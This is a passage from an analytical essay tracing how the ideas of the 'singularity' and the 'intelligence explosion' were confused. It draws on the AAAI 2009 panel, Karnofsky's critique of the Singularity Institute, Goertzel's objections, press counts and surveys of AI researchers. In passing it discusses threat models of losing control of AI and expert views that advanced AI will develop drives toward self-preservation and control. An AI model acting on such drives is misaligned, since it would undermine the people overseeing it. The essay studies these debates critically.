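The rival term, "intelligence explosion", has also gained prestige. In September 2026, 22 people signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about what might follow if machines take over AI research. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They trace the idea to Good and Turing, and the word "singularity" does not appear in their main text.

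They define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. Good was interested in how far machines would surpass people, whereas this definition concerns only how fast AI improves. If machines steadily surpassed human ability over twenty years, there would be no explosion in the new sense, even if the result were just as dangerous. They borrow Kurzweil's way of measuring, in years of progress at the present pace, but apply it to AI alone and expect a break with the recent trend instead of a continuation.

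The benefit is that people can now argue about numbers. Chan and colleagues use a quantity r, which plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k. Once machines do all the research, r compares the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and speeds up if r is above 1. One analysis of past progress in three areas of AI research gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

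This directly answers Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find, since r already allows for it. The answer is tentative because the data are limited and the result could be reversed if researchers need ever larger experiments as their models grow. In that case, the evidence so far suggests that better software alone could not start an explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way, because some methods already allow researchers to predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones. Long training runs, which can take three months or more, might also slow progress. Chan and colleagues claim only that an explosion is possible, that the evidence is consistent with one, and that the productivity gains from today's AI have not yet reached the point that would trigger it.

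As the term "intelligence explosion" has caught on, it has acquired some of the ambiguity that its users were trying to escape. Chan and colleagues have to specify a "software-driven" explosion, because better chips could cause one too. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, used the plural in the title of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and he cites an article called "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion". Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that "singularity" also covered three things, though the three types of intelligence explosion are at least variants of one process.

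Predictions tied to a particular year have also returned. In 2012, one advantage of the term "intelligence explosion" was that nobody had attached a year to it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project titled *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. A journalist who now writes that people worried about AI expect a transforming event in a particular year is no longer confusing them with Kurzweil, though the year is different.

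A person's vocabulary also doesn't show whether they are hopeful or afraid. Altman and Pachocki work for the same company, but Altman wrote about a gentle singularity, while Pachocki signed a paper that mentions human extinction as an extreme possibility. The same paper says an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and perhaps also factories that build things atom by atom, the technology that the young Yudkowsky had wanted to outrun. Singularity University's *Ray Kurzweil* page still describes its chancellor as a specialist in "Exponential Thinking", but Kurzweil now warns about a military race for superintelligence.

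Their recommendations differ more than their hopes and fears. Kurzweil wants development to continue, with precautions, while Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop. Chan and colleagues want governments to know what is happening inside the companies, and to prepare ways to slow or limit automated research before they need them.

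## What the merging cost each side

The merging did harm only if someone lost money, support or a fair hearing because others took Kurzweil's ideas and the Singularity Institute's for the same thing. Evidence that people thought badly of Kurzweil or the Institute is not enough to show this. A claim of harm is documented if a record shows both the loss and the reason for it. Many such claims rest on the word of someone with a stake in the matter, or are only conjecture.

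The merging deprived Yudkowsky of at least one chance to defend his real argument in public. Horgan has admitted that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he took Yudkowsky for Kurzweil's disciple. One bad interview is a small loss, but it would matter much more if the scientists and donors who could have given the argument credibility had made the same mistake.

### The AAAI panel

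In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel of 25, which included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. AAAI's list of panel members does not include Kurzweil, Bostrom or anyone from the Singularity Institute. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

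AAAI asked the panel to consider how machines might match or surpass human intelligence, what might follow, and what people could do in advance. It also asked the panel to respond to the fear of losing control of intelligent machines. In describing the task, AAAI mentioned popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but also Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, so the panel had a serious source for the fear from the start.

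In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that popular expectations ranged from utopia to catastrophe. The utopian view was "perhaps best captured in the writings of Ray Kurzweil and others", while popular novels and films fuelled the fear of losing control. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control.

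Horvitz and Selman distinguished the two sides, putting hope and fear at opposite ends of a range and listing the intelligence explosion separately from the singularity. But they attributed the hope to Kurzweil, who had written books about the coming utopia, and traced the fear to fiction, so a reader of their summary would not learn that anybody had a reasoned argument for expecting a catastrophe.

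The panel's members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and estimate the likelihood and risk of different kinds. But the group working on these questions also recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and focusing on shorter-term problems. Elsewhere in the report, the chairs discussed privacy and malware that criminals might build to learn about their victims. Some panelists believed that people outside the field felt urgency, and the chairs gave *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples.

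Horvitz and Selman's summary of the panel shows how little leading AI researchers thought of the risk argument in 2009, but whether Kurzweil was to blame is conjecture. Horvitz and Selman did not explain the panel's scepticism, so readers can't tell whether its members had found a flaw in Good's reasoning or were tired of hearing about Kurzweil's book. The members also had a professional reason for doubt, unrelated to Kurzweil. AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing, and people who have struggled for decades to make machines slightly more intelligent will not readily believe in an intelligence explosion.

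In an online discussion with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky called the panel's members eminent scientists from outside his field, and said he would assume they had made a "snap judgment" until he saw their reasoning. He thought academics had nothing to gain by getting such a question right and every incentive to dismiss anything that sounded silly. Hanson thought it was hubris to treat world-class AI experts as outsiders on the future of AI. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had neither written up his main arguments compactly for standard journals nor asked the panelists for their reasons. Yudkowsky answered that senior researchers would ignore him unless he made a huge effort, and probably even then.

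He had a stake in the matter when he made his remark about incentives, and he offered no evidence about what the panelists had considered. He did not blame Kurzweil in the exchange. He said of such experts, "They have no idea I exist." If he was right, they can't have mistaken him for Kurzweil's disciple. They might still have heard of his institute and ignored it because of its name, but that is a guess.

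### Karnofsky's reasons

Donors are easier to study than scientists here, because one potential supporter of the institute published a very long list of reasons for not funding it. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which advises people on where to give money. In a 2010 post on its blog, he wrote that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, though he planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and encouraged interested readers to go too. He set out his full case against funding the institute on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

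In one of his three main objections to the institute's argument, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it had built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the most intelligent and best-qualified people in the world had checked the proof. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%. The proof might use the wrong definition of safety, or the AI might have a mistaken picture of the world, and complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. This objection does not depend on optimism about AI, and it leads close to Yudkowsky's current view that nobody should build a superintelligence under present conditions.

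His next objection was that the institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool that works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can take it or ask for another. Karnofsky imagined a program that calculates which action would most increase some quantity. A tool reports that action, whereas an agent carries it out. He thought nearly all existing software worked as a tool and that advanced AI could too. He also believed that by preparing to build Friendly agents, the institute encouraged the more dangerous design. Companies have since built agents as well as tools, so he was too confident about what the normal design would be, though that doesn't make agents any safer.

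He also thought that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence, while computers had been overtaking people in one field after another. Better tools might change the world enough to make any theory of Friendliness developed beforehand useless. He gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

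Karnofsky also thought the organisation argued badly for a group that had published so much, avoided tests of its own competence, and believed without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. It seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation because the stakes were so high, and noted that the institute's leading figures rejected it too.

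Karnofsky also complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. People had mentioned Kurzweil and Thiel to him as impressive supporters, but after watching both men speak at Singularity Summits, he had the impression that neither agreed with the institute's specific views. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions, and Karnofsky agreed with what he had heard Kurzweil say on the subject. A clear public statement from either man supporting the institute's arguments would have improved Karnofsky's opinion of it somewhat.

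Association with Kurzweil was therefore not among Karnofsky's reasons. He correctly distinguished the two positions, and on safety he preferred Kurzweil's. The institute's supporters had offered Kurzweil's name as an asset, and Karnofsky discounted it because he had listened to what Kurzweil said. He may have had a prejudice he didn't mention, but he wrote at length about the theft and the staff's competence, so he is unlikely to have kept quiet about Kurzweil out of politeness. He also called the reduction of extinction risks a promising area for philanthropy, which he probably would not have done if he had thought the whole subject was only a pessimistic version of Kurzweil's vision.

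Muehlhauser, who ran the institute by then, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute hadn't answered clearly. In the discussion that followed, he said its recent improvements, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, came directly from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers after taking over, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. An executive director has little reason to exaggerate his organisation's incompetence, even if he can blame his predecessors, so his account is good evidence that the institute's poor standing with donors was partly its own doing.

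Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the supporters he met had argued that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them.

### Other explanations for the low standing

Hanson and Karnofsky each noticed that the institute published little in forms that academics read. Its people also had few credentials. In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed this by phone with Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had matched donations to the institute, and they published an edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Karnofsky said he saw little of the technical record he would expect from people hoping to make useful innovations in AI. Tallinn replied that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch for their intelligence and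 their grasp of the problem. His endorsement was sincere, but it came from a supporter and was not equivalent to a publication record.

The claim was also unfamiliar. Tallinn had found in conversation that AI developers weren't necessarily aware of the problem of making AI Friendly. An engineer who hears for the first time that success in his field might kill everyone will probably doubt it, regardless of who tells him or what they call it.

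Researchers also had no working system on which to test the idea. Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, or even before the computer existed. Tallinn had said that it was as though they were trying to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wondered whether there was a bomb at all, and whether the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. He found the notions of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he expected them not to apply to whatever happened.

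Yudkowsky's own early writing probably added to the confusion. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, quotes a version of Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in which he extended the growth of computing speed and arrived at 2021. Readers who remembered that passage had some reason to think of Kurzweil. Years later, Ben Garfinkel went back to the old documents for *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* and got the impression that a dramatic and confident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage.

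These explanations all predict roughly the same neglect. The institute had no academic posts, few papers and "Singularity" on its letterhead, so its case can't show which explanation mattered most. Two comparisons in Goertzel's review are more helpful because each involves different authors making much the same argument.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. According to Goertzel, readers who knew the subject had already seen its core arguments presented more casually by Vinge, Kurzweil and others. The journal accepted the paper despite the notorious word in its title, but Chalmers was already a celebrated philosopher, so this shows only that the word did not always prevent academic publication. Someone less famous might have suffered more for using it.

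Goertzel made a similar comparison between Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He found nearly all of the core ideas of *Superintelligence* in Yudkowsky's writing from before or around the same time. He thought Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who liked to feel they belonged to a club of very bright people, while Bostrom wrote for the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world". If Goertzel is right about the ideas, much of their earlier neglect was due to who presented them and how. But Bostrom also avoided the word "singularity", and his book appeared just as AI was improving noticeably. Because these three changes happened together, we can't tell from the comparison how much each one mattered.

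There is one hint that mixing hope with fear made the danger seem less pressing. The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the AAAI panel's findings as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, along with a comment on them. The commentator contrasted the Singularity with climate change, because talk about the Singularity was "only in part about avoiding disaster". In the commentator's view, nobody needed to plead for help, since more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons". A risk advocate would consider this backwards, because people who join for happy reasons may build the machine without making it safe. However, this is only one person's comment, and there is no sign that any researcher or donor acted on it.

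### What the association brought in return

Tallinn told Karnofsky by phone that the institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that this was by far its most important contribution. He admitted knowing little about its research, but he valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread these ideas. He did not say that the Summit had recruited him, so it would be wrong to attribute his money to Kurzweil's ability to draw an audience. But he put the probability of a disastrous, very rapid takeoff this century in double digits, and for someone who believes that, getting a few hundred more people to think about the danger is worth some confusion over names.

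The Summit also reached sceptics. Karnofsky kept recommending the event, though he did not recommend the charity that ran it. Chalmers spoke at one, and Yudkowsky cited him to Hanson as an outsider who had come to the question and started to break it into parts, which he accused the AAAI panel of failing to do. When the institute finally gave up its name, money from the sale of the Summit to Kurzweil's school paid for research on Friendly AI.

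The kinds of benefit are therefore documented, but nobody has counted how many donors or researchers came because of Kurzweil and stayed because of Yudkowsky. If the institute had kept its distance from Kurzweil from the beginning, fewer people would have mistaken its argument for his, but fewer would have heard of it. Obscurity is one of the better explanations for why the AAAI panel attributed the fear of AI to novels and films, so an earlier separation might not have raised the institute's standing.

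### What alarm might do to AI research

The optimists' complaints are about the warnings themselves. Ben Goertzel was well placed to know both camps. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Goertzel was the institute's director of research, but he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship weakened when a new president took over, and the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Any harm this did to Goertzel came from the two sides separating.

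In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) objected to the belief that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He accepted that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but didn't accept that this was likely. He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from things he had heard. Its steps were mostly those Yudkowsky later gave Horgan, from the vast range of possible minds to rapid self-improvement. It also included the claim that human values are so fragile that an AI with roughly human ones could soon lose its respect for them.

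He found it fairly plausible that a mind picked at random would not care about people, but he doubted the rest. Human values had changed a lot over history without collapsing, and he expected machines to approach the dangerous level gradually. He wanted researchers to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. People could then decide, knowing much more, whether to continue or pause. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, because such a proof would have to assume laws of physics that physicists keep revising.

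The reception of Goertzel's own work prompted the essay, which appeared on IEET, the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He reports that people influenced by the Singularity Institute had swamped the comments on an earlier post about OpenCog, hoping his project would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied, half in jest, that anyone who avoided building helpful AI because of such speculation was killing his grandmother, since advanced AI would help cure diseases.

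Goertzel is an interested party, but the comments he described were on a public blog, so there is no reason to doubt that he received them. The larger harm he feared was hypothetical. He was glad that so few people believed the idea, and wrote that if more did, they would stop building general AI and publishing papers on how to do it.

The commenters attacked Goertzel because they distinguished his project from the kind they thought safe, so the harm didn't come from merging either. Goertzel drew the line just as sharply, but he listed Bostrom with Kurzweil and Hanson among the people who knew the institute's view well and didn't share it. That placement is odd, because four years later Bostrom published a book in which doom is the default outcome.

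By 2015 many more people had heard the warning. In his review of the book, Goertzel described "a minor epidemic of pessimism" in the media. People used to tell him he was nuts when he said he worked on machines as intelligent as humans. Now they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already built one, and then whether Stephen Hawking was worried that it would kill everybody. Goertzel repeated a remark by Google's Peter Norvig that people had suddenly gone from outrage at AI's failure to outrage at its possible success.

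Goertzel feared that the warnings might lead to tight restrictions on AI research. He took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even for limiting its development to a small group of government-approved researchers, and he thought Yudkowsky was more open about wanting a small elite to do the work in secret. He complained that people talked as though both men had shown the worst case to be likely, when they had shown only how terrible it would be. He also thought the danger came mainly from designing AI as a system that maximises a reward.

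These are serious criticisms of Bostrom's argument, but as evidence of harm they show only that a critic with a stake in the field feared for its future. The critic also reported widespread new optimism about whether general AI was achievable, which counts against that fear. Over the next decade, companies built systems far more capable than anything available in 2015. Some researcher may have lost a grant or chosen another career because of the warnings, and it would be hard to find out, but the warnings clearly didn't stop the field.

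### Kurzweil's reputation

On 19 December 2014, a few months after Bostrom's book came out, Time published Kurzweil's essay "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence". The magazine introduced it by saying that two great thinkers, presumably Hawking and Musk, saw danger in AI, and promised advice on what to do about it. The essay is evidence that Kurzweil considered the fear widespread enough to argue with, but not that the fear had damaged him.

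One news report on Kurzweil's essay suggests that other people's fear of machines had not made him an outcast. Business Insider's *KURZWEIL* mentioned his work for Google and said he had written five books on AI, including a recent bestseller. The essay itself had appeared in a national magazine. The report took its headline from his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, although he acknowledged that most people in the field expected it to take longer. The headline also shows that journalists wanted a date from him, even when he had written about fear.

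Kurzweil's reputation did suffer among scientists, but for other reasons. In 2008 Horgan attacked his claims about progress in medicine and brain science, and in 2009 the AAAI panel chose his books to represent the utopian view it doubted. Others disliked his open hopes of immortality, which even sympathetic readers may think a strange basis for a technological forecast. In "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker recounts that Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 57, when Kurzweil was 22, and that Kurzweil spent some time after college wondering how to bring the dead back to life. Kurzweil told Rolling Stone that a person is a "mind file" with no backup, so when the hardware dies, the software dies with it.

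All of this criticism concerns Kurzweil's own statements, and much of it came before the warnings of 2014. It would have been just as strong if Yudkowsky had written nothing. Someone may have avoided Kurzweil's books because they associated the singularity with killer machines, but that is pure conjecture. The institute that issued the warnings had, after all, given him a platform every year from 2006 to 2012.

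### Standing in the 2020s

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked together. Few people who read Yudkowsky in 2009 would have expected ministers to discuss the subject at all.

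The AAAI has also changed how it treats the subject. Its first presidential panel on the future classed many questions about AI safety and artificial general intelligence as concerns of the lay public. The report of the next panel, AAAI (2025), has separate chapters on AI ethics and safety and on artificial general intelligence. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the first in a series of video discussions between members of the team was about general intelligence.

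The risk argument recovered, so the connection with Kurzweil did not permanently discredit it. The connection may still have delayed the recovery by some years, though nobody knows how many. By 2023 famous scientists supported the argument, its main ideas had new names, and researchers had powerful systems to study. The lack of such systems therefore looks like an important reason for the earlier neglect. The argument recovered even though Yudkowsky's old messages about reaching the singularity as fast as possible were still online.

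In 2009 Horvitz reported that his colleagues were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and that a few of them wanted it properly defined. In September 2026 he was one of the 22 people who signed a paper that defined it and judged it possible.

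## What press counts, surveys and experiments can show

Researchers have studied attitudes to AI through press counts, surveys and experiments, but they designed almost none of these studies to measure how often people merge the two ideas or whether merging them makes readers less willing to believe the warning.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

The largest press count is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, a co-chair of the earlier AAAI panel. They searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published between 1986 and mid-2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three workers on an online marketplace to read each paragraph, rate its relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and mark which hopes and concerns from a fixed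 list it expressed.

The list has one code for hopeful mentions of a singularity, covering benefits such as immortality, and another for fearful mentions, covering machines replacing or killing people. A third code is "loss of control", with Skynet, the hostile network in the *Terminator* films, as an example. Bostrom's warning would fit both the fearful code and "loss of control", so counting only one of them would probably miss some articles about it.

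The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Fast and Horvitz plot the two singularity codes year by year, but give no figures for them in the text and don't discuss them among their main trends.

The tripling rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. To avoid missing rare topics, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. They checked this rule on military uses of AI and found that 81% of the labels were right. If labels for loss of control were wrong equally often, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Requiring two votes would have removed the false labels for military uses but missed 41% of the real ones. The rise probably isn't peculiar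 to one newspaper, because a program trained on the labelled paragraphs found a similar trend in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

A label also shows only that an article mentions a fear, not that anyone in the article shares it. One of the examples is a 2009 report of computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The scientists were apparently the AAAI panel, whose members were mostly sceptical about such a loss.

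Fast and Horvitz also identified the newspaper's subject keywords most strongly associated with AI in each period. Their sample for 2000–2004 includes "nanotechnology" and "longevity", and their sample for 2010–2015 includes "doomsday". These keywords are weak evidence of a shift from Kurzweil's subjects to Bostrom's, because a keyword could qualify with only two AI articles, and Joy was already warning about nanotechnology in 2000.

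The press count therefore shows that a major newspaper wrote more about losing control of AI, but not how often its reporters confused Yudkowsky or Bostrom with Kurzweil. To find that out, someone would have to read the articles that contain both hope and fear and check which views each one attributes to whom. Counting those articles would not be enough, because Shermer's 2017 article would be included even though he kept the two camps apart.

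### What AI researchers think of the intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the newest edition, from 2024.

The surveys include a question about Good's idea that doesn't use the word "singularity". In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents rated how likely an argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback could have a large effect in less than five years.

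*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29% of respondents thought it likely or quite likely, 21% thought the chance about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was in the 41–60% band in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The AAAI panel had sounded more sceptical, but it was a small, hand-picked group, so the comparison can't show that opinion in the field had changed.

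Answers to a related question suggest that many researchers find superintelligence more plausible than a sudden intelligence explosion. The survey asked about the time after "high-level machine intelligence", the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 median estimate of a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. Those answers are compatible with the slow rise Walsh thought possible, but they don't show what goals the machines would have.

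The surveys include a separate question about whether the outcome would be good or bad. In 2016, respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction given as the example. A researcher who answers this way treats Kurzweil's future and Yudkowsky's as two possible results of the same invention, without confusing the two.

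*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports the newest survey's results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. It removed answers from people it had invited by mistake, analysed the remaining 1,580, and did not publish the results until September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

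Respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly lasting and severe loss of power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. About half put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. Yet 63% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed at its current pace or faster over the next five years. If the answers to both questions describe the same population, at least 14% of these researchers put the chance at 10% or higher and still don't want a slowdown, a combination of views that neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky represents well.

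Respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the newest one. That is close to Kurzweil's 2045, although his 2029 forecast describes a more similar milestone. A reporter who sees 2042 next to a 10% chance of extinction could easily conclude that AI researchers have combined Kurzweil's timetable with Bostrom's fear, although the respondents gave their own estimates.

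Support for safety research has also grown. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize safety more, compared with 47% in the 2016 survey by AI Impacts. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more safety research. But *Ethics and Governance* defined safety to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which someone could support without worrying about superintelligence. Portfolio mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

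Interviews give some idea of what researchers mean when they accept the argument for an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The 25 mostly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development itself, but disagreed about what would happen next. This many interviews can't show how common these views are.

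### How many experts knew the terms

An expert who has never come across the argument about an AI's goals might think of Kurzweil's curves or a film plot instead. Severin Field, who worked on the interviews, had earlier measured how well experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. For each term, the table gives the share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

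| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what an AI should want | 77% |
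| Markov random fields | A technical tool from machine learning | 41% |

Field's abstract understates what the experts knew. It gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Coherent extrapolated volition is also a harsh test, because someone can understand the danger without knowing one solution proposed in 2004.

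In Field's survey, people who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But his sample included several safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme he belonged to, who both knew the terms and worried about the risks. People who already worry may also be more likely to read about the subject.

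Another of Field's results shows why unfamiliarity with a term is poor evidence of confusion. Half of his respondents (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea behind instrumental convergence, though most of them didn't know the term. People who know neither the term nor the idea may have no view of the risk argument to confuse with Kurzweil's. Misattribution by experts is more plausible because 70% of the academics were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but the survey doesn't show that any of them made that mistake.

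### Changing what people read

Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings and asked them to rate nine statements about AI before and after reading it. Three of the readings were a text by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicts very fast progress in AI. The fourth, a Wired article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction, served as a baseline. Participants' concern rose slightly after reading, but the data weren't strong enough to show that any of the texts had caused the increase.

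Joy's fears drew on Kurzweil's forecast, which Russell's argument doesn't need. But the two writers also differ in style, fame, expertise and the technologies they discuss, so even if Russell had been much more persuasive, nobody could have said which difference was responsible.

One participant did connect a reading with Kurzweil. Asked what was most implausible about it, this person cited a prediction based on "OOM-level improvements" (improvements by orders of magnitude) and said it "smells strongly" of the thinking in Kurzweil's books. The complaint fits Aschenbrenner's text best. If Aschenbrenner did extrapolate such a trend, the comparison is justified, because an objection to Kurzweil's method applies to him too. The participant was less fair to Kurzweil, who did not think that a chip would have human-level intelligence just because it had as many transistors as the brain has neurons.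 Field published only a selection of the answers, so the comment shows only that at least one expert held a resemblance to Kurzweil against an argument about AI.

Another accusation is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Lee made this complaint in 2020, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested it in experiments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, they found that reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms.

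This counts against the simplest form of Lee's complaint, in which each person has a limited supply of worry. It doesn't settle whether governments and funders neglect present harms, because their time and money are limited even if citizens can worry about both extinction and present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of extinction might distract from real harms by attracting hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT attracted the investment and also made people more afraid.

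Hoes and Gilardi's result is relevant to the merging of the two ideas mainly for its method. It suggests that a short text can change how much people worry about AI, and so that a well-designed experiment could detect whether mentioning Kurzweil weakens the effect.

### A direct test

To measure directly how a link to Kurzweil affects the credibility of warnings about superintelligence, researchers would randomly divide readers into two groups and show both the same argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. One group's version would also link the argument to Kurzweil, for example by introducing him as the best-known writer on the subject. Both groups would then rate how credible the argument was. Because chance alone would decide who saw his name, a reliable difference between the groups' ratings would show how much the link lowered or raised the argument's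 credibility. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

A third group could read an introduction that mentions another famous inventor, to test whether any celebrity's name has the same effect. The researchers could also ask every reader whether the author predicts a date for superintelligence or expects people to merge with machines. If the text contains neither claim, and readers who saw Kurzweil's name more often say that it does, then mentioning him has led some readers to credit the author with claims the text doesn't make. The ratings alone couldn't show this, because readers who dislike Kurzweil might give lower ratings without misunderstanding the text.

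A separate comparison could replace "intelligence explosion" with "singularity" and change nothing else. The researchers would have to define both terms the same way, because small changes of definition can have large effects. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could automate every occupation, the median date was 2098, 56 years later than the median for when they could do every task.

Such a test would need many more readers than Field had. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

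n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

readers, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. In Field's survey σ was about 1.2 on a five-point scale. To detect a difference of a fifth of a point, each group would need about 580 people. Only 87 of Field's participants continued past the readings, or about 22 for each text. If he had compared only the final ratings of two groups that size, he could have relied on finding a difference only if it was about a full point. His failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that the choice of author doesn't matter.

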